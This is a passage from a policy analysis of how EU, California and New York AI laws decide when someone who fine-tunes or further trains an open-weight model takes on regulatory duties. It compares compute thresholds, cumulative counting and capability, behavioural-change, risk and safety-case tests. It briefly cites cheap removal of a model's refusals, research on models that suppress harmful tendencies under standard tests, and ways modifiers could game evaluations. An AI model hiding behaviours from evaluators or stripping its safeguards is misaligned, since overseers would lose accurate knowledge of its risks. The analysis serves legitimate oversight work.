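| 10^27 | 3.3×10^26 | $250 million |

Someone who modifies a model in the last row can use more than 30 times the compute of the EU's systemic-risk threshold without becoming a provider. Yet spending $30,000 on modifying the smallest model does make someone a provider, even though the result is very unlikely to be dangerous. The duties in the second case are light, but a rule meant to identify risky modifications should not cover that case and miss the first.

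Exempt training can also accumulate as a model passes from one company to another. If four unrelated companies in turn each add 30% to the training compute of the model they receive, the final model will have used nearly three times as much compute as the one the first company received. None of the four will have exceeded the threshold, provided that each may treat the model it received as the original.

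The Commission would reply that it wants to catch very few modifiers, and it has good reasons. Most modified models are harmless, regulators have limited staff, and small companies might stop using open models if fine-tuning brought legal duties. The provider of a model as large as M also has systemic-risk duties, so the model still gets some scrutiny.

That is a good argument for a high threshold, but not for one that rises with the size of the starting model. A fixed limit of 10^25 operations would also spare almost everyone, because reaching it would cost $7.5 million at M's price, and it would still catch the modifier in Case 3. Scaling laws provide a better reason for using a percentage. If the Case 3 company continued M's pretraining on similar data, the 30% increase in compute would lower the removable part of the loss by only about 4%, and the new model might not differ much from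 M. This reasoning does not hold when the company uses the same compute for reinforcement learning or training on specialised data, where the gains can be far larger than scaling laws for pretraining predict.

Lawmakers could combine the two kinds of threshold, making a modifier responsible after adding one-third of the original compute or a fixed number of operations, whichever is lower. The US export rule also combined a fixed number with a percentage, but it used the higher of the two, which protects people who modify small models and does nothing about large ones. The EU already has a fixed limit for systemic-risk models, its substitute figure of 3.3×10^24 operations, but it applies only when the original compute is unknown. If that figure were the upper limit for every systemic-risk model, it would cover Case 3 and Case 2, whose modifier spends $3 million. It would not cover Case 1,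 and neither would any other compute threshold that exempted ordinary fine-tuning.

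## Counting all the compute in a model's history

A company can train a model with 1.2×10^26 operations in one run or in three rounds of 4×10^25. If a law applies a threshold of 10^26 operations to each round separately, it covers only the model trained in a single run, although the two models may be equally capable. Cumulative counting avoids this by adding together the original training and all further training. The EU counts this way for its systemic-risk threshold, and California and New York laws have similar clauses.

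Adding up a model's training compute is simple when one company does all the training. When someone modifies an open-weight model, part of the total is inherited compute, which others used to train the model earlier. Counting inherited compute toward the modifier's total would impose legal duties on anyone who fine-tunes a large enough model, but excluding it would let a company add a great deal of training to someone else's model without any such duties.

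### The gap in Executive Order 14110

The US executive order of 2023 applied to any model that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. The order did not specify whether to count the operations in a model's whole history or only those in its main training run.

The government could have fixed this without a new order. Pistillo and Villalobos explain that the 10^26 figure was provisional and that the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to define the technical conditions that would replace it. The Secretary had not done so by the end of 2024, more than a year after the order. No known model had crossed the threshold by then, so the gap had no practical effect before President Trump revoked the order.

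### The definitions in SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. It is a much lighter law. Companies must publish information about their models and report serious incidents, but the law does not forbid them to release a dangerous model. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, contains two definitions that matter for further training:

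- A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".
- A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who "has used, or intends to use" at least enough compute on it to meet the specifications in the definition of a frontier model.

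The argument for counting inherited compute is that M's original training took 2×10^26 operations, so every fine-tuned copy of M was trained with more than 10^26 operations in total and is a frontier model. On this reading, anyone who fine-tunes M has trained a frontier model. The definition of a frontier developer refers back to the specifications for a frontier model, which include the original training run, so the person in Case 1 becomes a frontier developer by spending $75.

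A reader made this argument in a comment on Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post from shortly before the bill passed. The reader asked why the original run would not count for someone who fine-tunes. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, also thinks the law seems to include the original run. In support, Curl quotes the words "pre-training, fine-tuning". These words do not appear in the enacted definition, though the actual wording is close in meaning.

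The newsletter itself takes the opposite view, that only the person's own compute counts, because the definition refers to what "the person" has used. If inherited compute counted, anyone who had trained a frontier model would automatically have "used" enough compute, and the second half of the definition would add nothing. Courts usually try to avoid readings that make part of a law redundant.

That argument is good but not decisive, because "intends to use" also brings a developer within the law from the start of a large run, before it has used 10^26 operations. This explains why the legislature mentioned intended compute, but not why it also required that a person who has finished training "has used" enough.

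The own-compute reading also gives the sentence on later training a purpose, which is to prevent a company from avoiding the law by training in rounds. If a company trains a model with 6×10^25 operations and later adds 5×10^25 of its own, its total under that sentence is 1.1×10^26, and it is a frontier developer.

The words "the developer applies" probably protect original developers too. If a company publishes a model trained with 9×10^25 operations and others add another 2×10^25, their training should not make the company a frontier developer. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) omits these words from its summary and refers to modifications "applied to the model", which could include anyone's.

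The same words cause trouble for the inherited-compute reading when several companies train a model in turn. Suppose one company trains a model with 6×10^25 operations, and a second and then a third each add 3×10^25, for a total of 1.2×10^26. The sentence mentions only the original run and the modifications that "the developer" applies. Taken literally, it leaves out the second company's work, so the third company's total is 9×10^25. The third company's opponents could reply that the sentence lists what the total must include without excluding anything else, and that the finished model "was trained using" all 1.2×10^26 operations.

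The own-compute reading fits the text slightly better overall, but a court could adopt the other reading, particularly because the law requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes.

### Practical arguments for each reading

Curl's main practical objection to counting inherited compute is that modifiers may not know how much there is, which is also a problem for relative thresholds. Alibaba, for example, did not disclose the compute used to train its open-weight Qwen models, so both the state and a company that fine-tunes one of them may be unable to tell whether the total exceeds 10^26.

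Counting inherited compute could also extend regulation to companies that have little to do with AI development. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively and might technically become a frontier developer if it fine-tuned a large enough Qwen model for customer service.

On the other side, Curl warns that if inherited compute did not count, companies such as Cursor, the legal AI company Harvey and the chatbot company Character.AI could fine-tune open-weight models and offer models close to the best available with little oversight. This is the more serious concern for a law about catastrophic risk, since a finished model's capabilities do not depend on who paid for each part of its training.

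Neither example seems to reach the threshold yet. Training Qwen-2.5 72B used less than a tenth of the threshold compute, although later Qwen models may have used more. Cursor's Composer 2.5 is probably well below 10^26 even with Kimi K2.5's training included, so it falls outside the law on either reading. The disagreement would start to matter if xAI published the weights of Grok-3.

The question of inherited compute might matter sooner for closed models than for open ones. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models on the company's servers, and SB 53 covers a person who "initiated the training" of a frontier model as well as one who carried it out. If inherited compute counts, a customer who orders a small fine-tuning job on a model trained with more than 10^26 operations could be a frontier developer.

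### Official guidance

California has not said which reading is right. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend changes, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The department's web page for this review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, reproduces the definitions but does not address inherited compute. It invited comments until 1 June 2026. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the state's record of these required reports, listed none as filed as of August 2026.

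The instructions to the department give some support to the own-compute reading. The department must consider how easily people can tell whether the law applies to them, preferably before they begin training, and whether outsiders can check. It must also try to keep the term "frontier developer" for those who are "themselves at the frontier" of AI development, which someone who spends $75 on removing M's refusals is not. However, these instructions concern future changes to the definitions, and a court might give them little weight in interpreting the present ones.

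The legislative record is not much more help. A September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, describes the bill's targets as developers "who harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power", which seems to mean compute they use themselves. But its summary of the definition of a frontier model omits the sentence on later training, so the committee may not have considered open-weight models.

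Commentators mostly repeat that the total is cumulative. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* and the compliance guide in JD Supra's *California SB 53* both do this, and neither addresses whose compute counts toward the total.

Curl suggests that the Department of Technology compromise by counting all the compute in a model's history but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. Curl admits that "substantial" would need defining. The department can only make recommendations, so the legislature would have to change the law. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General redefine who was covered, but lawmakers removed that power before the final vote.

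### The revenue test and what developers must do

A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Lawmakers added a revenue test to the bill in July 2025 to spare startups. The threshold was initially $100 million, according to the committee's July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), and lawmakers had raised it to $500 million by September.

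Every frontier developer must:

- publish a short report when it releases a frontier model, giving facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger
- avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk
- refrain from retaliating against employees who report serious dangers

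A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, include summaries of its risk assessments in each release report, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Only large frontier developers face civil penalties for breaking the transparency and reporting rules, up to $1 million per violation.

Under the inherited-compute reading, the person in Case 1 would have to put a page of basic facts online before publishing the modified copy, but would face no civil penalty under these rules for forgetting. That makes the reading less alarming, but the result would still be strange. If thousands of people modified M, the rules would produce thousands of nearly identical pages that revealed very little about risk.

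The same reading burdens companies above the revenue line. The test counts all of a company's revenue, whether or not it comes from AI. Out of Control cites a count of about 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. If one of them fine-tuned M to answer customers' questions and released the result, it would need a full framework for catastrophic risk. The newsletter also objects that revenue has no bearing on danger, since a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer when a small company makes it.

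A revenue test has one advantage over SB 1047's dollar thresholds, because falling compute prices do not weaken it. Because the test includes affiliates' revenue, a large company also cannot avoid the heavier duties by having a small subsidiary do the fine-tuning.

SB 53 does not add up affiliates' compute in the same way. If only a company's own compute counts, a company might try to split a run of 1.2×10^26 operations between two subsidiaries so that neither used enough to become a frontier developer. A court would probably be unsympathetic, but the definition does not expressly rule this out.

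### Substantially modified models

California requires frontier developers to publish the same release report for a new frontier model and for "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The state therefore has less need than the EU to decide when a modified model becomes a new one.

The law does not define "substantially modified" or set a compute threshold for it. Each large frontier developer must instead explain in its own framework how it decides when a modification requires a new report. Suppose M's developer did the Case 2 training itself, adding little compute but making M a much better agent. The developer would publish a new report if its framework used capabilities as the test, but might not if the test was only added compute. Smaller frontier developers do not have to write a framework, so they must interpret the phrase themselves.

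Out of Control raises the concern that a third party's changes could force the original developer to update its report, even when the third party is anonymous and has downloaded the weights. The text makes this unlikely because the duty falls on a frontier developer "deploying" the modified version, which means making it available to others. M's developer does not deploy a copy that a stranger has changed and published. It would still do no harm to add the sentence the newsletter proposes, which states that unaffiliated modifiers create no new reporting duties for the original developer.

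Under the own-compute reading, two companies could also have different reporting duties for the same training. Suppose a large AI company is already a frontier developer because of its own models, and it releases a substantially modified version of M. The reporting duty covers modified versions of any "existing frontier model", without specifying that the model must be the company's own, so the company might have to publish a report. A company with no frontier model of its own could do the same training and publish nothing. The JD Supra guide refers to a company being a frontier developer "for a model", and a court could avoid the difference by treating the status this way.

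### New York's first version and distillation

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The version they first passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had no clause on fine-tuning. It defined two kinds of frontier model:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million
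- a smaller model made by distillation from one of those, at a compute cost of more than $5 million

"Compute cost" meant the cost of the "final training run" at market prices, which makes the status of a modified model unclear. In Case 3, the final run could be the $45 million of continued pretraining, which would put the modified model below the $100 million threshold even though M was above it. The phrase could also mean the main run as opposed to earlier experiments, in which case the modified model would keep M's cost of $150 million.

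The answer made no difference to the modifier, because the duties applied only to a "large developer", a person who had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. None of the modifiers in the four cases spent half that much. In effect, New York initially counted only the modifier's own compute, measured in dollars.

The spending test also limited the distillation clause. At M's cost per operation, $6 million would buy 8×10^24 operations for distilling M into a smaller model. That model would count as a frontier model with only 8% of the compute normally required. But the company that made it would have no duties unless it had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models. The clause would mainly have affected leading developers making smaller versions of their own or each other's models. According to the New York State Senate, the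 bill as first introduced did not have the $5 million minimum, so it would have treated even very cheap distilled models as frontier models.

### New York's amended version

The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amendment removed the training-cost test and the distillation clause.

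The New York State Senate text (2026) copies SB 53's definitions almost word for word, including the sentence on later training and the requirement that a frontier developer "has used, or intends to use" enough compute. Both readings of the California law are therefore possible in New York too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises that companies which only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. This advice does not cover the harder case of a company that changes the weights.

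According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with* California law, lawmakers also replaced the $100 million spending test with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York's act differs from California's in two ways that could matter for modified models. First, its definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". Two companies that deliberately shared a training run could therefore count as one frontier developer, but unrelated companies that trained the same model one after the other could not. Second, the act provides for regulations, and New York has created an office in its Department of Financial Services to implement it. That office may be able to settle whether inherited compute counts sooner than California can, because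 California's legislature must vote on any change to the definitions.

Without the distillation clause, a student model counts only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. Curl notes that a developer could train a large teacher and release a smaller student that performs nearly as well but falls below the threshold. Curl suggests adding the teacher's compute to the student's, but accepts that the teacher's compute would often be hard to trace. If the same company makes both models, it avoids only some of the rules, because training the teacher already makes it a frontier developer. If it is also a large frontier developer, it must assess the risks of using the teacher internally. But the company can release the student without a report.

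### The four cases and the cost of each reading

The table applies to both SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. It also includes the earlier example of two companies that each contribute 9×10^25 operations to one model, a case that SB 1047 probably would not have covered.

| | Total compute | Is the modifier a frontier developer if inherited compute counts? | Is it one if only its own compute counts? |
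|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: $75 to remove refusals | 2.000001×10^26 | Yes | No |
| Case 2: $3 million of reinforcement learning | 2.04×10^26 | Yes | No |
| Case 3: $45 million of continued pretraining | 2.6×10^26 | Yes | No |
| Case 4: heavy training of a smaller model | 2.4×10^25 | No | No |
| Two companies, 9×10^25 each | 1.8×10^26 | Yes | No |

If inherited compute counts, the amount of further training makes no difference once the starting model is above 10^26 operations. Cases 1 and 3 have the same result, although Case 3 costs 600,000 times as much. If only the modifier's own compute counts, the new model is regulated only if the modifier uses more than 10^26 operations, which would cost $75 million at M's price. The company in Case 3 is well short of that. M's developer would have published a report on M, but nobody would have to publish one on the model the public could use, or assess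 what the extra training had added.

Case 4 falls outside both readings because the finished model's total training compute is below the threshold. Cumulative counting gives the same total however a company divides up the training, but it still does not cover a capable model if the threshold is set too high.

Missing Case 3 seems a worse mistake than including Case 1. A person who modifies M for $75 has few duties under either law and, in California, faces no civil penalty for neglecting them. If Case 3 is missed, a $45 million training run on one of the world's largest models goes unreported, and lawmakers wanted to know about that sort of event. The strongest reason to prefer the own-compute reading is that modifiers can apply it with information they already have.

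Legislators could avoid most of this trade-off by counting the total compute but exempting modifiers who add less than a minimum amount. Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% proposal works this way, and for Model M it sets the minimum at 3×10^25 operations, the same figure that SB 1047 used for fine-tuning. Either rule would cover Case 3 and the two companies with 9×10^25 operations each, but not Case 1. To cover Case 2 as well, the minimum would have to be below 4×10^24 operations. Training with that much compute still costs about $3 million, far more than most companies would spend adapting a model to answer their customers.

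## Tests based on what the modified model can do

In Case 2, a company spends $3 million to make Model M a much better agent. This adds only 2% to M's compute, so SB 1047's thresholds, the EU's one-third test and the 15% proposal all let it pass. A law could look at the finished model instead, in at least four ways:

- Under a capability test, the law applies to a modified model that reaches a set level of ability, such as completing a certain share of simulated cyberattacks.
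- Under a behavioural-change test, a modified model counts as new if it behaves differently enough from the original.
- Under a risk test, the law applies if the modification makes serious harm materially more likely or more severe.
- A safety-case test starts from the original developer's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a particular use. The law applies if that argument no longer holds for the modified model.

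These tests can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose evaluators get the following invented results in Case 2. A higher ability level means the model can handle harder problems.

| | Model M | M after the Case 2 training |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cyberattacks completed | 20% | 45% |
| Ability levels in four broad domains | 5.0, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 | 5.1, 5.0, 5.1, 5.4 |
| Harmful requests refused | 95% | 95% |

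### A set level of capability

The modifier, or an evaluator it hires, would run the cyberattack exercises before release, because nobody can recall published weights. The law would cover the modified model if the level were set at 40%, but not if it were set at 50%. M's score and the compute used to train either model would not matter. The "similar performance" test in early drafts of SB 1047 worked this way, but with general benchmarks.

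Chance affects results near the boundary. If the modified model's true success rate is 45% and the test has 100 exercises, it will score below 40% roughly one time in seven. With 400 exercises, that happens about one time in fifty. A modifier could also repeat a short test until the model scored low enough, so the law would have to require modifiers to report every attempt.

A capability test cannot identify new models if the original is already above the level. If M itself completed 45% of the attacks, every copy of M would pass the 40% mark, including one that a company had trained only to write in its house style. Lawmakers who wanted to exclude such copies would need a second condition on how much the model had changed.

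### The Joint Research Centre's study of behavioural change

The most detailed proposal for measuring that change is *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two methods. They ran no experiments, and they set no threshold because they consider that a policy choice. The European Commission (2025) says the collection that includes this study informed its guidelines, but the study does not represent the Commission's position.

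The method they prefer compares "capability profiles". A companion study, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, proposes measuring ability in four cognitive domains, including logical reasoning. It uses a procedure called ADeLe, which rates how demanding each test question is. A model's level in a domain then depends on how well it copes as the questions get harder. The distance between two models is the sum of the differences in their levels, ignoring whether each level went up or down. For Case 2:

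0.1 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.6

An alternative is to take only the largest difference, 0.4. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because successive changes in the same direction add up. If four companies in turn each move a model by 0.3 in the same direction, the last version is 1.2 away from the first. Each company's change is small, so a regulator would notice the total change only by comparing the last version with the first.

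The other method compares the models' answers to individual questions. Two models can have the same overall score but get different questions right. A measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement) shows how far they agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly, and they choose the same option 90% of the time. Unrelated models with those scores would agree about 65% of the time:

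expected agreement = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.653

CAPA = (0.90 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.71

A CAPA of 1 means two models agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models do. The full version of the measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, which makes it more sensitive. A modified model would count as new if its CAPA with the original fell below a set figure.

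Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because general-purpose models are defined by their wide range of tasks, and because profiles depend less on the choice of benchmark. They accept that a profile will not show much if a modification improves a model at only a few specific tasks. This is a serious drawback in Case 2, where the model completes more than twice as many attacks as before but its profile moves by only 0.6, mostly in one domain. It would count as a new model under a threshold of 0.5 but not under a threshold of 1, and no data yet show which threshold is more sensible.

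CAPA can be limited to a chosen field, but it was designed for multiple-choice questions, whereas an agent's work is a long series of actions. A version for open-ended answers exists, but its inventors did not test it.

Neither method distinguishes improvement from damage. A company that made M safer by removing its knowledge of dangerous biology could create a "new" model. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that removing skills from a model is much easier than adding them, so some of the largest distances might come from modifications that made a model worse. Removing M's refusals, as in Case 1, would hardly change its capability profile. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of the model's tendencies, such as how readily it complies with harmful requests, but leave this for future work.

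Whoever modifies an open-weight model has both sets of weights, so they could make these comparisons before release. The same test could apply when M's developer trains M further, because Pacchiardi and colleagues think the result should not depend on how the modification came about. Under the Commission's guidelines, by contrast, a model remains the same model however its original provider modifies it.

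Even a precise measurement of a change does not establish whether it is large enough to matter legally. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a sample report on a fine-tuned model whose rate of recommending urgent medical care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. The report presents this drop as evidence of a possible "substantial modification" under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but leaves the conclusion to lawyers because those rules set no numerical threshold.

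### Whether the modification raises the risk

A risk test would count the loss of refusals in Case 1 and ignore harmless changes in style. The evaluator must consider what the model can do, which requests it refuses, and who can use it. In December 2025, Hacker and Holweg argued in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a modification should count as substantial under the AI Act if it substantially increases at least one relevant risk, such as discrimination or help with biological weapons. They would also excuse a modification that increases one risk but reduces several others, if the reduced risks matter most for the model's purpose. These two rules conflict when the risk that increases is catastrophic, and the first rule is safer to follow.

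The EU already has a working version of a comparative risk test in its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code that providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the model to cause large-scale harm.
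- The model scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference likely to increase the risk materially.

The company must also leave a margin for measurement error and for what it does not know about the reference model. A model that qualifies does not need an independent outside evaluation.

The Case 2 model would probably fail the second condition, because its score on simulated attacks rises from 20% to 45%. Its maker would have to argue that the increase makes no material difference to the danger, which would be difficult. However, the code does not apply to this company under the one-third test. The comparison reduces the work of providers that the law already covers, and lawmakers would have to change the rules to use it to decide which modifiers the law covers.

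M might not qualify as a reference model either. It must have been on the market before the code was published or have gone through a full risk assessment. The company making the comparison also needs enough information to carry out such an assessment itself, and the weights alone may not provide that.

A risk test can also give different results for the same weights, depending on how the company releases them. The Case 2 company can block suspicious customers if it offers the model only through a monitored service. Publishing the weights later would raise the risk without any further training, so the company would need to repeat the assessment before changing how it releases the model.

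### Whether the original safety case still holds

Williams and colleagues list the failure of the original safety case as one possible reason to regulate a modifier. Before release, the modifier would check each claim in the safety case that its training might have affected. It would not have to build a complete argument of its own if the original one still worked.

Suppose M's developer argued that M was safe to publish because it could not complete most simulated attacks, and treated a completion rate above 30% as unsafe. The Case 2 training invalidates that argument. But suppose the developer had also fine-tuned M on a $5 million budget, reached 50%, and shown that the remaining risk was acceptable. The modified model would then stay within the safety case, and its maker would have no new duties. Williams and colleagues call this allowance for later modification a "buffer".

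Of the four tests, this is probably the fairest to modifiers, because it takes account of work M's developer has already done. But it works only if that developer has written a safety case and shared enough of it. It also rewards vagueness, because modifiers can invalidate precise claims in more ways.

Aviation regulators use a similar approach. Williams and colleagues write that a company that wants to modify a certified aircraft must show that the whole aircraft is still safe with the new part. Minor changes receive less scrutiny, and an extensive redesign may need a completely new certificate.

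M's developer might also approve some modifications in advance. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) describes a precedent from the US Food and Drug Administration, which can authorise a plan for future changes to a medical device. Changes that follow the plan and meet its acceptance criteria need no new application. The paper also warns that one fine-tuned model is not a reliable guide to another made with the same recipe, so each modifier would still have to check its own result. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can guarantee in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon.

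### How results depend on the tester

A model may score poorly only because the evaluator did not try hard enough to draw out its abilities. According to *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), standard behavioural tests cannot reliably distinguish a model that lacks a harmful tendency from one that has learned to suppress it. The paper proposes fine-tuning a small part of the model to see whether the behaviour appears. OpenAI likewise had to train gpt-oss further to find out how much it could do in biology.

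A modifier that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to test its modified model lazily. If the test compares that model with the original, the modifier also has a reason to test the original thoroughly. If the Case 2 company gives the original model, M, better tools and many attempts at each exercise, M might complete 40% of the attacks instead of 20%, and the modified model's 45% would then look like a small improvement.

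Regulators can set a standard for how hard evaluators must try to bring out a model's abilities. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* requires evaluators to match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and lists fine-tuning among the techniques evaluators can use. A law could also require evaluators to use the same tools, number of attempts and budget when they compare the original and modified models. This would make the results harder to manipulate, though evaluators could still miss an ability that both models have.

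### Knowing when to test, and paying for it

A modifier may have no reason to suspect that its model has become more dangerous. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes 40 runs in which researchers fine-tuned eight models on harmless data using LoRA, a method that needs relatively little compute. The models became less likely to refuse harmful requests in 22 runs and kept their refusals in the other 18. If a law required testing only when risk had increased, a company doing this kind of fine-tuning would have to test its model to learn whether the requirement applied.

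The study also offers a partial solution, a simple classifier fitted to each original model's internal states and applied during fine-tuning. In seven of the eight models, 25 of the 200 training steps were enough for it to separate the runs that would weaken refusals from those that would not. A similar check could warn modifiers early if it works on much larger models and other kinds of training.

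Heim and Koessler conclude that capability tests are a poor first filter because regulators need something companies can measure easily and early. Waiting until after training to test is less of a problem for modifiers than for companies training a new model from scratch. A test before release can still prevent most of the harm if the modifier knows it has to do one.

A stronger objection is that this testing takes a lot of skilled labour. The Code of Practice suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations and using a team whose members have qualifications such as a relevant PhD or three years' experience. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Testing one in a thousand of them to this standard would take a single team about 150 years.

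Computing power is a smaller part of the expense. All the experiments in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours* took about 541 GPU-hours, or roughly $1,600 at an assumed $3 per hour, though the models were much smaller than M. Skilled people are harder to find. The company in Case 2 could probably afford to hire them with its $3 million budget, but the person in Case 1 could not.

Benchmarks also go out of date. Models eventually answer nearly every question, or learn the answers from their training data, and a score that was exceptional one year may be ordinary the next. Comparing two models' scores removes the need for a fixed level, but it doesn't work if both are close to 100%. Compute thresholds go out of date too. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update its 2023 threshold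 because tens of models may soon pass it. Both kinds of rule need regular revision, but capability tests need it more often.

### Two-step rules

Lawmakers can spare most modifiers expensive testing by requiring it only when a figure the modifier already knows, such as how much compute it used, is above a threshold. Heim and Koessler recommend this approach for new models. They would allow regulators to require some precautions once a model crosses the threshold, as long as companies could drop them if tests showed they were unnecessary.

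Williams and colleagues sketch a test of this kind for modifiers, which applies only if the law already regulates the original model. A modifier must register if it knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or if it has another reason to believe that the risk could have become unacceptable. Such reasons include a warning from the original developer, a large gain on tasks from high-risk fields, and substantial use of compute. The modifier must also show either that the risk is still acceptable or that it has taken effective precautions.

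For compute, they suggest a high initial limit, such as 10% of the threshold for regulating original models. Under the EU's threshold, that is 10^24 operations, which would cost $750,000 at M's price. The table shows the result of applying this limit to the four cases.

| | More than 10^24 operations added? | Safeguards knowingly removed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | No | Yes | The modifier must show that the model is safe enough |
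| Case 2 | Yes | No | The modifier must show that the model is safe enough |
| Case 3 | Yes | No | The modifier must show that the model is safe enough |
| Case 4 | Yes | No | No duties if the law starts at 10^25, because it did not cover the original model |

Case 2 would not be covered if lawmakers instead set the limit at 10% of California's 10^26 threshold, because the company's 4×10^24 operations would be below the resulting limit of 10^25. Case 4 is not covered, for the same reason it was not covered by SB 1047. Lawmakers could correct this by applying the trigger to any model whose total compute is above the threshold.

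In Case 1, the trigger would impose a demanding duty on someone who had spent $75. Williams and colleagues suggest an exemption if the original developer has shown that the model cannot pose an unacceptable risk even without its safeguards. One thorough evaluation by M's developer could then replace thousands required of people who lack the means to do them. If M fails that evaluation, its developer learns before publication that removing the refusals would make it dangerous.

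Hacker and Holweg would keep the EU's one-third test but add a "consequence scan", in which the modifier considers what could go wrong, how severe it would be and how likely it is. Either a large amount of compute or a major risk would normally make the modifier a provider. The scan costs less than a full evaluation and could catch Case 2, since the modifier should see that a much better agent might also be better at cyberattacks. But the modifier makes that judgement itself and has an interest in finding no major risk.

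Another possible trigger is the subject of the training data. A law could require tests after any training on material about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, however little compute it took. This would catch some dangerous modifications that use too little compute to reach a compute limit. But Williams and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to separate such material from ordinary biology. The rule would also miss Case 2 if the company trained M on everyday office and programming tasks.

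Harmless-looking data can cause unexpected changes too. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tried to predict unintended behaviour from the data before training. Filters that looked for keywords or related meanings detected none of it. A method that used the model itself did better. In one test, it gave a useful warning but badly underestimated the change, predicting that a behaviour would appear 23.2% of the time when the actual rate after fine-tuning was 63.4%. On one model, the method took 449 seconds of computing time, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning.

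Better evidence could help lawmakers choose the trigger. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose experiments that apply one method of modification to several models, vary the compute, the data and the strength of the modification, and measure how much each model's capability profile changes. If the amount of compute or data reliably predicted that change, regulators could set a limit on compute or data and exempt modifiers below it from testing. They would need a separate limit for each common method, because LoRA, for example, can change a model with much less compute than full fine-tuning. For Case 2, the experiments would also have to measure dangerous abilities directly, because a large improvement in a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks may barely change a broad profile.

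## Measuring further training and what a compute rule misses

Every rule based on compute depends on someone counting the operations, and regulators mostly leave the counting to the companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the three jurisdictions it examined had an independent technical way to check a company's figure or find undisclosed training runs.

### Estimating the original compute

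A modifier knows roughly how much compute it has used. To apply a threshold set as a share of the original compute, it also needs the original developer's figure. Many developers keep this figure secret. No law now requires them to give it to modifiers, though the June 2024 draft of SB 1047 would have.

Anyone who downloads Model M can count its parameters and work out how many are active for each token. Estimating its training compute also requires the number of training tokens, which the weights do not reveal. Suppose M has 417 billion active parameters and its developer trained it on 80 trillion tokens, which gives 2×10^26 operations. A modifier who does not know the token count might think anything from 40 to 120 trillion plausible.

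| Guessed training tokens | Estimated original compute | EU one-third threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 40 trillion | 1.0×10^26 | 3.3×10^25 |
| 80 trillion (correct) | 2.0×10^26 | 6.7×10^25 |
| 120 trillion | 3.0×10^26 | 1.0×10^26 |

The company in Case 3 adds 6×10^25 operations, so it would count as a provider on the lowest guess but not on the other two. The result changes at 72 trillion tokens, 10% below the correct number. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines accept any estimate that a company believes to be accurate within 30%, so two honest companies could do the same training on M and reach opposite conclusions about their duties.

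For continued pretraining, the calculation has a shortcut. The number of active parameters is the same before and after, so it cancels out:

added compute ÷ original compute = added tokens ÷ original tokens

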